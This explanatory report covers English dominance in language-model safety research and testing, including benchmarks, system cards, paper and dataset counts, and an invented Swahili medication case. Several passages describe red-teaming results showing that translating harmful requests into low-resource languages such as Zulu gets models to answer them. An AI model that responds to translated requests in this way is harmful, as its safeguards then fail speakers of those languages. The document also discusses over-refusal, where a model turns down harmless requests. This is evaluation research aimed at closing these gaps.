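# English-language dominance in AI safety research and evaluation, and the harms it can miss

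## How language models are made safe and tested, and three ways a harm can be missed

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read and write dozens of languages, and people use them all over the world. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) documents that most research on their safety is done in English. Unsafe answers include those that help someone commit a crime, encourage self-harm, give dangerous medical advice, demean a group of people or, at the extreme, help with building weapons. To measure how often a model gives such answers, testers send it requests, usually in English.

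Which harms does the dominance of English in AI safety research and evaluation leave undetected or unnamed? Do findings since 2023 show a structural blind spot in global assessments of AI risk, meaning that they miss certain harms because of lasting features of how the field works, rather than chance or a passing delay?

### From training text to a safety score

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the stages in which developers usually build a model: collecting and cleaning data, a long first round of training (pre-training), a second round that adjusts the model's behaviour (post-training), integration into a product, release, and monitoring after release. During pre-training the model processes billions or trillions of examples. The resulting "base model" has broad knowledge but does not reliably refuse any kind of request.

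*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's in-house testers, describes pre-training data as predominantly English, but says the smaller amount of text in other languages is often enough to make a model usable in them. A model can therefore become fluent in a language without anyone having prepared it to be safe in that language.

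Next, safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on pairs of requests and good answers, where the good answer to a harmful request is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Both methods need examples in a particular language. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, write that the data for teaching models to follow instructions is almost entirely English, and that most work on fitting models to human preferences is also in English. Developers who rely on English data are counting on cross-lingual transfer, meaning they hope that a model trained to refuse a request in English will also refuse it in Swahili.

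Having other language models write the examples is a cheaper way to reach more languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), language models generate the training data, translate it, adapt it to local culture and judge the results. The researchers review part of the cultural material by hand, in the languages they used to develop the method. The quality of the safety training therefore depends on how well these models handle each language.

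Safety training can cause over-refusal, where the model turns down a harmless request, such as a question about what paracetamol is for. A test that counts only harmful answers will give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything.

Developers also look for faults before and after release. In red-teaming, people (or other models) try to make a model behave harmfully. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) describes the practice as "disproportionately conducted in English". Red-teaming is slow and hard to repeat exactly, so developers and researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test requests with fixed rules for scoring the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that benchmarks make models easy to compare but measure "preexisting notions of harm", while a human red team can find a kind of harm that nobody had listed.

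*AILuminate* (2025), from the industry and research consortium MLCommons, is a good example of a benchmark because MLCommons publishes most of the rules. It covers twelve categories of harm, from violent crimes to "specialized advice" on health, law, money and elections. MLCommons commissioned 1,000 test requests per category for the official set, 12,000 in all, and keeps that set confidential so that nobody can train a model to pass it. An automated judge, made up of a group of language models whose labels MLCommons combines, marks each answer as violating the rules or not. People label a small share of the answers to check the judge.

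The result is a harmful-response rate:

harmful-response rate = (answers labelled harmful ÷ all answers) × 100%

In papers, this is also called the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. The top grade in *AILuminate* requires a rate of no more than 0.1%, or at most twelve bad answers to 12,000 requests.

Papers differ in what they count as harmful, and this affects the rates of harm they report. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for ten countries, counts partial or indirect guidance as a successful attack. A stricter definition would give a lower rate for the same answers. The suite also counts irrelevant and incoherent replies separately. A model that produces nonsense because it did not understand the request has done no harm, but its reply should not count as a refusal.

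The first release of the *AILuminate* benchmark supported only US English. MLCommons now lists French as available, with Chinese and Hindi in development. The judge consists of one or more language models, whose training text is skewed toward English like that of the model under test.

A guard model is a classifier, separate from the language model, that screens incoming requests or outgoing answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Guard models need their own training examples, so the question of language also applies to them.

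### Languages with much data and languages with little

A high-resource language has a lot of digital text and labelled data for training models, while a low-resource language has little. Labelled data is data that people have marked up for a task, for instance by tagging sentences as hateful or not. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), the standard reference, sorts languages into six classes by how much unlabelled and labelled data they have. It measures unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data by the number of entries in two large catalogues of language datasets.

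| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | Much of both kinds | English, Spanish, Japanese |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Much text, less labelled data | Russian, Korean, Vietnamese |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew, Afrikaans |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | A small set of labelled data | Swahili, Zulu, Irish |
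| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Fijian, Cherokee |
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri |

Joshi and colleagues treat classes 0 to 2 as the languages with limited or no data. Class 2 is a reasonable upper limit for "low-resource", though safety papers draw the line in different places. The scheme is six years old and uses rough proxies, so a language near a boundary may well belong in a different class now.

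The amount of text available in a language does not depend only on how many people speak it. Joshi and colleagues compare two national languages, one with 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, the other with 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles. The table also leaves out most languages, since its rows add up to 2,485 and the world has more than 7,000.

### Three ways to miss a harm

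Take an invented case. A woman in Dodoma, in Tanzania, has two boxes of tablets with different brand names and a grandson with a fever. She asks a chatbot, in Swahili, whether he can take both at once. Both contain paracetamol, so taking both would double the dose. The chatbot replies in good Swahili that the two are fine together. (The setting is not far-fetched: unsafe medical advice is among the harms in GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, a project of the mobile operators' association.)

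Now suppose the developer did test for this, but only in English. The test item described two brands with the same ingredient, and the model gave the right warning, so the developer correctly recorded a pass for English. The simplest way to miss a harm is to not test in the language where it occurs. The remedy is also simple in principle, since running the same item in Swahili would expose the fault.

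Even if somebody does run the test in Swahili, errors in translation or grading can make the score wrong. A human or machine translator may turn "both at once" into "either one", so that the model's "yes" is a correct answer to a question the woman did not ask. *CultureGuard* (2025), which describes the making of a multilingual guard model, names two errors to expect from machine translation of safety data: the label flips, for example from unsafe to safe, or the meaning shifts. Even when the translation is correct, an automated judge that is weak in Swahili may label a harmful answer "harmless" because it is polite and contains medical words. The judge may also label a harmless answer "harmful", which makes the Swahili score look worse than it should.

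Scoring rules can also hide a harm, even when the judge understands the answer perfectly. *AILuminate* instructs its annotators not to evaluate health advice for accuracy, and to accept an answer if it carries a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to see a professional. Under that rule, "yes, give him both, but do consult a doctor" passes. The rule makes some sense because most annotators are not doctors, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report that automated judges are also less dependable in medicine than in simpler matters like spotting hate speech. The rule applies equally to English and Swahili answers, but it becomes a bigger problem if a model's medical advice is worse in Swahili, because it hides that difference.

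The last way a harm can be missed is that the list of harms has no entry for it. In this version of the example, the chatbot gives no advice about the tablets and tells the woman, in faultless Swahili, to ask a pharmacist or a doctor. But the nearest of either is a day's travel away, the shop that sold her the boxes is the only place to ask, and she gives the boy tablets from both boxes. A competent Swahili-speaking judge understands the reply correctly and marks it acceptable, because the rule for specialized advice always accepts a refusal or a referral. The list of harms includes medical advice without a warning, but not sending people to help that does not exist where they live. A test for over-refusal might catch the case, but it would count it as a lapse in helpfulness, and the person reading the safety report would not learn of it.

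In these cases, no category exists for the harm. They may or may not be examples of what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls "hermeneutical injustice", the unfair disadvantage of people whose experience does not fit the shared stock of concepts. A harm that is not on the list adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of a harmful-response rate, so the rate is the same whether that harm is rare or happens every day.

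These cases can overlap. A rule that ignores accuracy could count as a misreading or as a missing category ("wrong medical advice"), depending on the wording of the list. The distinction is still useful because each fault needs a different fix.

### A perfect translation

Testing a benchmark in more languages does not by itself add the categories of harm it lacks. Suppose somebody translated an English safety benchmark perfectly into all 7,000 languages, and fluent speakers of each language scored every answer correctly. In every language, the benchmark would still omit the harms its designers had not thought of, such as the referral to an absent pharmacist.

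In the opposite case, the developer's list covers every possible harm, but the developer tests for them only in English. The tests would still miss the grandmother's first chatbot, the one that approved both boxes.

The nearest published argument is in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026), which disputes the claim that automated red-teaming makes human testers unnecessary. Gaikwad argues that automated methods may well search a given list of harms faster and more cheaply than people do, but that no search limited to that list, however thorough, can find a harm that is not on it. He therefore proposes measuring separately how efficiently testers search the list and how fast they add to it.

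Whether a category is missing depends on which circumstances the list's writers know, not just on their language. A Tanzanian nurse writing in English could supply the entry about the pharmacist, while a team in California could leave it out even if they wrote in Swahili. English still matters because people who cannot work in it have a harder time adding to the standard lists, and because the people who write those lists, in Gaikwad's view, tend to share a few countries as well as a language.

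Transcreation falls between translating a test and writing a new one. It means rewriting an item to fit another place's institutions, people and circumstances. Film studios do this routinely. *An image speaks a thousand words, but can everyone listen?* (2024) gives the example of *Inside Out*, where the vegetable that children hate is broccoli in the American version and bell pepper in the Japanese one. For safety tests, *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) uses items in four versions, combining each language (English or Korean) with each setting (American or Korean). Comparing the four lets a researcher separate the effect of the language from the effect of the place.

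A well-translated test request can still be a poor fit for the country where it is used. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) lists requests that received top marks for translation quality but presuppose something American, such as a Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Transcreation can fix this by adapting the request to the local setting, but the rewriter starts from an existing item and keeps its harmful intent, so the result is a local version of a harm that somebody had already listed.

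How far that reaches depends on how broad the categories are. Choi and colleagues give the example of fraud built on *jeonse*, the Korean system in which a tenant gives the landlord a large lump-sum deposit. They write that translating generic English requests will never uncover it. The English lists do include "fraud", so they have a broad category for it but no item that tests it. A Korean rewriting an item about rental scams might well think of *jeonse*. To avoid relying on chance, Choi and colleagues use 25 kinds of harm common to all ten countries and 25 specific to each country. A language model with web search proposes the local ones, and two native speakers rank them. All 50 for each country still have to fit under the same five headings, from criminal activities to political misinformation, so a harm that fits none of them would be left out.

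## How far English dominates safety research and testing

In the Dodoma example, the developer missed the double dose because it had tested the model only in English. How often that happens depends on how much safety work goes on in other languages. People who say English dominates this work can mean that researchers write their papers in English, that the test requests are in English, or that developers and official bodies report tests in few other languages.

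A safety paper can be written in one language and study another. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) was written in English, mostly by researchers at an institute in Warsaw, and is about safety datasets that cover 111 languages. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) is an English-language paper about a safety dataset in Albanian. Conversely, a Chinese laboratory could run an English benchmark and publish the results in Chinese. The Albanian dataset will help Albanian speakers only once a developer uses it and fixes the faults it exposes.

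The language a paper is written in probably matters least for missed harms, since a researcher can find a harm in Albanian and describe it in English. But it makes research harder to count, because a reviewer who searches in English will mostly find papers in English.

### Counting papers

Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from the 2020 to 2024 conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language technology. Each paper's abstract contained the word "safe" or "safety". They excluded 28% as unrelated to the safety of language models, which left a little over 200. They then sorted these by hand according to whether they studied only English, one other language, or several languages. If a paper named no language, they looked up the datasets it used.

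English-only papers outnumbered all others combined by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. English came up nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. English-only papers led in every topic, and by the most in methods for training models to behave safely and attacks that get around that training. There was almost no multilingual work on privacy and policy.

Papers also tend to study languages other than English in groups. Chinese, Arabic and Spanish mostly appear as one of several languages in a multilingual comparison. Afrikaans appears in a single paper, which covers about 30 languages. Yong and colleagues argue that such a paper leaves little room for what is specific to Afrikaans or its speakers. That seems right, because a researcher comparing 30 languages needs test items that work in all of them.

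How far can one trust the sorting? Four pairs of annotators each labelled the same 20 papers, a different 20 for each pair. For most of the questions they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators' average kappa was 0.81 for whether a paper covers any language besides English and 0.80 for whether it names its languages. If two people would agree on half the papers by chance, a kappa of 0.80 means that they agreed on 90%. For the list of languages in each paper, the average Jaccard similarity (the number of languages on both annotators' lists divided by the number on at least one) was 0.96. Agreement on topics averaged 0.83 but varied more from pair to pair, so the breakdown by topic is somewhat less reliable than the breakdown by language. Errors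 in one paper out of ten would change the lead of 83 but not come close to removing it.

English-only work stayed well ahead as the field expanded, and its lead grew from 5 papers to 83, but that growth doesn't by itself show that English took a larger share. If a field has 10 English-only papers and 5 others, the gap is 5; if both kinds multiply by ten, the gap is 50 but the proportions are unchanged. Yong and colleagues do write that the growth went disproportionately to English-only research, but they also describe multilingual work as growing and call that trend encouraging.

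The choice of papers could bias the count in either direction. Yong and colleagues picked ACL venues because they believe these publish more linguistically diverse work than big machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. If they are right, a count of the whole field would show English to be more dominant than theirs does.

The keywords may also cause the search to miss non-English research. A paper about hateful posts in Hausa may not use the words "safe" or "safety", and there is quite a lot of such research. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) lists several collections of hateful or offensive posts in African languages, including one that relied on local fact-checkers instead of outside annotators. A broader search would find more papers like these, but it would also find English papers on hate speech that don't use the keywords.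 To cancel the English lead for 2024, it would have to find 83 more papers on the non-English side than on the English side, which is possible, though nothing in these sources suggests it.

A count of published papers also can't show whether researchers wrote few studies of languages such as Nepali or conferences turned them down. Papers about a single language other than English were 46% more likely than English-only papers to appear at a workshop, which is usually easier to get into than a main conference. Yong and colleagues take this as a sign that such work faces a higher barrier. They also point out that they saw only published papers, and that reviewers may prefer a multilingual study to one of a single language such as Nepali.

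### Naming the language

The linguist Emily Bender has long asked researchers to state which language they study, even when it is English. Yong and colleagues checked whether the papers in their survey followed this practice, known as Bender's rule. Every paper on a language other than English, or on several languages, named the languages it studied, but 50.6% of the English-only papers never mentioned English.

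When a paper doesn't name the language it tested, readers can mistake a result about English for a result about the model in general. Suppose a paper reports that a model answers 2% of harmful requests, but doesn't say that all the requests were in English. Readers will take the 2% as a fact about the model, though it may not hold in Swahili. The omission also makes it harder to find out which languages the field has covered, because someone has to dig through the papers' datasets, as Yong and colleagues did.

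Yong and colleagues suggest that the organisers of ACL venues publish which languages each submitted paper studies. The submission form already has a field for this, but the organisers keep the answers private. If they published them, anyone could repeat the survey each year without reading 300 papers. Yong and colleagues presented the survey at one of these venues, the EMNLP conference in Suzhou, in November 2025.

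### Work since 2024

The survey stops at the end of 2024, and researchers have published a good deal since. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) offers a test set and a guard model for Taiwanese Mandarin, and the Albanian dataset appeared two months later. Each covers a single language or variety, the kind of work that Yong and colleagues rarely found.

A newer literature review by Krasnodębska and colleagues covers papers from June 2021 to June 2025. Another, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), covers work after 2020, including many papers from 2025 and 2026.

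| Review | Where the reviewers searched | Papers kept | English-only papers counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | ACL conferences and workshops, 2020–2024 | A little over 200 | Yes |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | Google Scholar, the references of an earlier survey, an AI search tool | 43 | No |
| Lemofouet and colleagues | Three databases of research papers | 50 | No |

The newer reviews deliberately exclude English-only papers, so the figures of 43 and 50 can't be compared with those from Yong and colleagues to identify a trend, or used to measure how far ahead English is now. The reviews do show how much work there is on other languages and which languages it covers. Krasnodębska and colleagues found a noticeable rise in publications from late 2023 onwards, so non-English safety research has grown, but neither review shows whether it is catching up with English research.

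Krasnodębska and colleagues started from a Google Scholar query that returned about 2,500 results, and stopped reading after two consecutive pages had nothing relevant. After adding papers from the other two searches and removing duplicates, they had 68 to read in full, and kept 43. They write that they very probably missed datasets for low-resource languages and for particular regions. They also say they left out papers on a single language because these resembled the others in construction and findings. The exclusion can't have been complete, since ten of the datasets they counted cover just one language, but it could have removed a good study that covered only Albanian, for example.

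Of the 43 papers on these languages, only 11 proposed a way to make models safer, and most of the rest measured existing models. This fits the earlier finding that English is furthest ahead in work on safety training. It also means that researchers may measure a safety gap in Bengali without suggesting how to close it.

Lemofouet and colleagues began with about 1,500 records. Automatic filters and a language model cut these to 70, and reviewers, who also checked the language model's rejections, kept 50. They name three safety benchmarks for African languages: one for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, one built on African policy documents, and one on truthfulness. They name at least five for Southeast Asia. Their search terms included "African languages", Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic, so the shortage of African benchmarks is unlikely to come from a search that omitted African languages.

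All three reviews are skewed toward research written in English. ACL venues publish in English, Krasnodębska and colleagues searched with English terms, and Lemofouet and colleagues state that they included only studies in English. A paper written in Chinese for a Chinese journal would probably be absent from all three counts. So the reviews can't show what share of safety research is written in English, and they probably understate the amount of work on Chinese. Finding out by how much would require a search in Chinese. The reviews probably also miss papers in Japanese, Russian or Portuguese, though presumably fewer of them.

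### Which languages the test data covers

The language of the test data matters more for missed harms than the language of the paper. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Röttger and colleagues in which 78.5% of safety datasets were exclusively in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) gives the count as 113 of 144 datasets.

This is a useful check because it counts datasets instead of papers and doesn't depend on whether an abstract contains the word "safety". It supports the same conclusion as the count by Yong and colleagues. They cite an earlier review, by Dong and colleagues in 2024, which found that every public safety evaluation dataset it examined included English, and that only two were bilingual, in English and Chinese.

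The Krasnodębska review suggests that the 31 datasets that include another language are spread unevenly over the world's languages. Its reviewers worked from a slightly different collection, which they sorted by the six classes of Joshi and colleagues, described earlier, and the number of datasets differs sharply between classes.

| Class | Languages in the class | Speakers | Datasets with at least one language from the class |
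|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (most data) | 7 | 2.5 billion | 89.7% |
| 4 | 18 | 1.6 billion | 69.2% |
| 3 | 28 | 1.1 billion | 48.7% |
| 2 | 19 | 300 million | 28.2% |
| 1 | 222 | 1.0 billion | 20.5% |
| 0 (almost none) | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | 7.7% |

The percentages fit a base of 39 datasets, so the 7.7% in the bottom row would be three datasets. The table overstates coverage of the lower classes, because a dataset counts for a class even if it includes only one language from it. For example, a dataset that includes one of the 2,191 languages in class 0 counts for the whole class.

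Chinese was the most common language other than English, appearing in 22 datasets, followed by French in 19 and Italian in 18. Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appeared once each. The number of speakers doesn't explain this order, since Italian has fewer speakers than several languages that appeared less often.

The label "Chinese" also hides regional differences. Krasnodębska and colleagues merged regional varieties, such as Brazilian and European Portuguese, because many papers don't say which one they tested, so Bender's rule applies to varieties as well as languages. The Taiwanese benchmark is based on the hypothesis that a guard model for Taiwanese Mandarin needs knowledge of Taiwan from its pre-training, and that translated safety data is not enough. If that is correct, 22 datasets in "Chinese" may be of little use to a developer checking whether a model is safe for users in Taiwan.

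Some of the test data counted as non-English was originally written in English. At least eight of the studies in the Krasnodębska review relied on machine translation alone for their non-English test requests. A count of languages does not distinguish these requests from ones written by native speakers.

Onuoha and colleagues examined 21 resources and 25 "language slices" in Hausa, Swahili and French. A language slice is the part of a multilingual dataset that belongs to one language. For each slice, they recorded 31 fields, including who wrote the text, whether a native speaker reviewed it, how far the annotators agreed, and whether outsiders can get the data. Under their counting rules, 20 of the resources qualified as separate datasets.

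The audit found that a dataset's advertised size is a poor guide to the amount or quality of its data in any one language. A collection described as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples might contain only a few hundred requests in the language a developer cares about, all machine-translated and checked by one person. Papers sometimes described text as written by native speakers when the audit traced it to a translation from English. Annotator agreement scores were most often missing for the language with the least data, sometimes for a good reason, such as sparing people long exposure to abusive text. Several datasets that looked separate had relabelled the same posts.

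In one project, the same team put Hausa and Swahili through the same translation and checking steps. Part of the Hausa material fell below the project's own minimum for translation quality, while the Swahili material passed comfortably. Carelessness can't easily explain the difference, and anyone who reads only that the project "covers Hausa and Swahili" would miss it.

They also found no native-language data on self-harm or sexual content in either African language, Hausa or Swahili, although more datasets include Swahili. A developer who wanted to test how a model handles a suicidal user in Swahili would therefore have to translate a test or write one.

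Onuoha and colleagues studied only three languages, and they chose French partly because several datasets cover it well. They classify Swahili as mid-resource based on the number of datasets available for it, while other researchers classify it as low-resource based on its share of web text. These caveats don't weaken the most important finding here, that a dataset can cover Swahili without testing Swahili speakers' questions about self-harm.

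### What developers report

A developer has its own tests and needn't rely on public datasets. It describes a new model and the tests it ran in a document called a system card or system report.

Yong and colleagues looked at the top models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and found 24 with a published report. Twenty of these models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming in several languages. A developer may test in Swahili without reporting it, so the count measures reporting, and actual practice could be better. But people outside the company can't credit it with tests it hasn't described.

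Yong and colleagues also observed that multilingual red-teaming mostly covers the languages for which developers fine-tuned the model. That leaves out languages the model learned only in pre-training, which testers working from the official list of supported languages will never try.

By 2026 at least some developers named the languages they tested, which is much better than only calling the tests "multilingual". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, lists seven: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. In these languages, Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests in 16 policy areas, and harmless requests on sensitive subjects in the same areas to measure over-refusal. Its single-request tests on child safety and on suicide and self-harm also covered all seven languages.

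All seven languages have a lot of digital text, and none is in the three classes that Joshi and colleagues treat as having little or no data. Anthropic describes Claude as multilingual and says that "output quality varies by language", and the card has a separate section on multilingual capability with results from two benchmarks. So the company expects people to use the model in other languages too, but the card's safety results for single requests come from these seven.

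Anthropic also reports that, across all seven languages combined, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the harmful requests when it ran without the instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website. The card lists the subjects that lowered the figure, mostly illegal drugs, but does not break the figure down by language.

A pooled figure can hide a lot. Suppose that each language supplied a seventh of the requests. Then a model that was perfect in six languages and gave harmless responses to only 62.7% of the requests in the seventh would also score 94.67%:

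(6 × 100% + 62.7%) ÷ 7 ≈ 94.67%

That is the most extreme case the figure allows, and it is probably far from the truth. On Anthropic's website, where the extra instructions apply, the pooled rate was 99.53%. If every failure there were in a single language, that language's rate would still be about 96.7%. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card, reports minimal differences between the same seven languages for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The source is second-hand, but its finding makes it less likely that the pooled rate hides a very poor result in one language, such as Korean.

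When a model is tested in several languages, an average score can hide a failure in one of them. Yong and colleagues took published results for four older models in up to ten languages and added a column for each model's worst language. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, had an average harmlessness score of 69.32 but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.56 against 82.17) but a lower worst score (62.6 against 70.1), so ChatGPT seems safer by average and PaLM-2 seems safer by worst language. These models are long out of date, but a developer that adds Bengali to its tests and publishes only an average could still conceal a failure there.

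Anthropic also runs multi-turn tests, in which another Claude model plays a user who tries over several messages to lead the model towards something harmful. The card explains who writes the user's persona, goals and tactics, but its description of these tests doesn't specify a language. This omission matters because the model does much worse in the longer tests. On suicide and self-harm, again without the website's instructions, it handled 99.30% of single risky requests harmlessly but only 60% of the longer conversations appropriately. (With the instructions, the second figure was 94%.) The two tests use different grading, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But a longer conversation is a more realistic test of how a model would treat a suicidal person who writes in Hindi.

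Anthropic (2026) publishes summaries of its system cards for a general audience. Those for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in September and October, do not name the languages used in testing and refer readers to the full cards. One test they describe measures political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The example given is a pair of requests about healthcare policy, one from a Democratic and one from a Republican point of view. Translating that pair into Hindi would not change its focus on American politics.

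Anthropic's choice of languages resembles choices made elsewhere in the field, though one developer's choices don't show what the others do. The four languages that AILuminate covers or is preparing are all on Anthropic's list, and all six of Anthropic's languages other than English are among the ten that Krasnodębska and colleagues found most often in safety datasets. Testers who go beyond English seem to choose much the same languages, so each new multilingual test adds less coverage than its number of languages suggests. These tests help speakers of Arabic and Russian but mostly don't help speakers of Hausa.

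Government bodies have tested a slightly wider range of languages. A joint exercise led by Singapore's AI safety institute covered ten, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. A later exercise had a Swahili part, to which Kenya contributed. Native speakers reviewed the material and wrote some of it, and Onuoha and colleagues consider it serious work. It tested whether AI agents, which can use tools and take actions, would take part in fraud or leak sensitive information. It did not test for hate speech, self-harm, sexual content or any of the other subjects in their audit.

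## What tests in many languages have found since 2023

Researchers usually test whether safety training in English protects people who write in other languages by translating one set of harmful requests and comparing the rates of harmful responses across languages. GPT-4's results from 2023 show that a model could be safe in English and unsafe in Zulu. But developers have since replaced the models tested in the early studies, so those results don't show how a chatbot behaves in Zulu in 2026.

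### 2023 and 2024: models since replaced

Later papers often quote a figure of 79% from Yong, Menghini and Bach's *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). The researchers sent 520 harmful requests to GPT-4, both in English and machine-translated into twelve other languages, and translated its answers back into English. They labelled each answer by hand as harmful, a refusal, or unclear, meaning it was nonsense or neither helped nor refused.

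GPT-4 answered five of the 520 English requests harmfully, or 0.96%. It did far worse in the four low-resource languages.

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The 79% figure counts a request if GPT-4 answered it harmfully in at least one of the four low-resource languages, and no single language reached that rate. This measure fits an English speaker who wants a harmful answer and can try four translations. For a Zulu speaker who asks once, in Zulu, the rate is 53%, and the average across the four languages is 35%. Counted the same way as the 79%, the rate was 22% for a group of languages with a moderate amount of data and 11% for a high-resource group. The rate for Italian alone was 0.6%,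 slightly lower than for English.

The unclear answers make the four languages hard to rank. In Hmong, two thirds of the answers were unclear, often because GPT-4 only named the language or translated the request into English. Without the unclear answers, the harmful share rises to 76% for Zulu and 86% for Hmong, which moves Hmong from third place to first. Yong, Menghini and Bach did not find out whether bad translation or GPT-4's own weakness in these languages caused the unclear answers. They suggested that later researchers use human translations or requests written by native speakers.

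Most people who write in Zulu are not trying to get around a safeguard. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) introduced the MultiJail dataset and covered ordinary users as well as deliberate attackers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that the study found low-resource languages about three times as likely as high-resource ones to draw harmful content from a model, even when the user had no bad intent. This result is closer to the situation of the grandmother in Dodoma than the 79% figure is. However, the ratio doesn't show how often harm occurs, and it would be the same if the rates were only 3% and 1%.

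*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a broader test called XSafety, with 200 requests for each of 14 types of harm, including insults, crime, privacy and mental health, in ten widely spoken languages. Professional translators corrected machine translations of the requests in two rounds. ChatGPT judged most of the answers, which were first machine-translated into English where necessary. People checked a sample of 1,400 judgments and found 88.5% correct.

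The four models tested were ChatGPT, Google's PaLM-2, Meta's Llama 2 and Vicuna. On average, 8.0% of their answers were unsafe in English and 22.9% in the other languages. All four did worse outside English, but by very different amounts: ChatGPT went from 1.0% to 15.9%, and PaLM-2 from 10.3% to 18.7%. (The worst-language scores for Vicuna, ChatGPT and PaLM-2 in the previous section come from these results.)

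Damage from translation probably doesn't explain why the models did worse in languages other than English. Wang and colleagues took 13 of the 14 types from a Chinese dataset, so most of the English requests were translations too. If translation caused the gap, the models should have done better in Chinese than in English, but they did worse, and 16.7% of their answers in Chinese were unsafe.

A weakness in the scoring could explain part of the gap. One of the 14 types is a multiple-choice test of common sense about physical safety, where a wrong answer counts as unsafe. A model that understands Bengali poorly will get more of these questions wrong without being any more likely to help with a crime. Since this type makes up a fourteenth of the test, it could account for at most about 7 of the 15 percentage points between English and the other languages.

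Japanese had the third-highest unsafe rate, 29.9%, after Bengali and Hindi, although it is in the top class of the Joshi scheme. Wang and colleagues point to the training data of the particular models. A model can be trained on very little text in a language even when a great deal exists. Chinese, for instance, made up only 0.13% of Llama 2's pre-training data.

Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Lost in Translation*, then tested 39 models and found inconsistent safety even among five high-resource European languages.

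### Twelve languages of South Asia

In March 2026, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, two researchers at Oracle, published *IndicSafe*, a test of 500 requests on South Asian matters such as caste, religion, politics and false health claims. A team that knew the region wrote the requests in English, and native speakers translated them into twelve languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Nepali. A quarter of the requests are harmless, to measure over-refusal. Ten models gave 60,000 answers, and another model, GPT-4o, labelled them.

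| Label | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Safe | 50.5% |
| Unsafe | 18.7% |
| Refusal | 18.4% |
| Ambiguous | 12.4% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. Grok-3 gave unsafe answers 1.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 2.6% of the time, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4o Mini and nearly half for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5, two small models that were already old by 2026. Without those two, the average unsafe rate would be 11.5%. None of the 60,000 answers responded to a request in English, so the overall rates can't show how much safer the models were in English.

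The most striking number in *IndicSafe* is an agreement rate of 12.8% across languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri write that identical requests get different safety judgments "in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes". A reader could take this to mean that switching from Hindi to Tamil changes the outcome nine times out of ten. But the 12.8% is the share of requests for which every translation gets the same label, and that is a hard condition to meet with twelve languages. Suppose that each translation independently has an 84% chance of getting the label that is usual for that request. Then the chance that all twelve get it is

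0.84¹² ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

So an agreement rate near 12.8% is possible even if a model behaves the same way in most languages most of the time. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri give each model a separate consistency score, which ranges from 58% for Mistral-7B to 85% for Grok-3.

Some of the disagreement is also harmless. Under the labelling guidelines, "a clear and appropriate refusal" counts as safe, but there is a separate label for refusals. If a model declines a request in both Odia and Urdu, the judge could label one answer safe and the other a refusal, and the request would count as a disagreement. Random errors by the judge add more disagreement. If it mislabelled one answer in twenty, a perfectly consistent model would get twelve matching labels only about 54% of the time.

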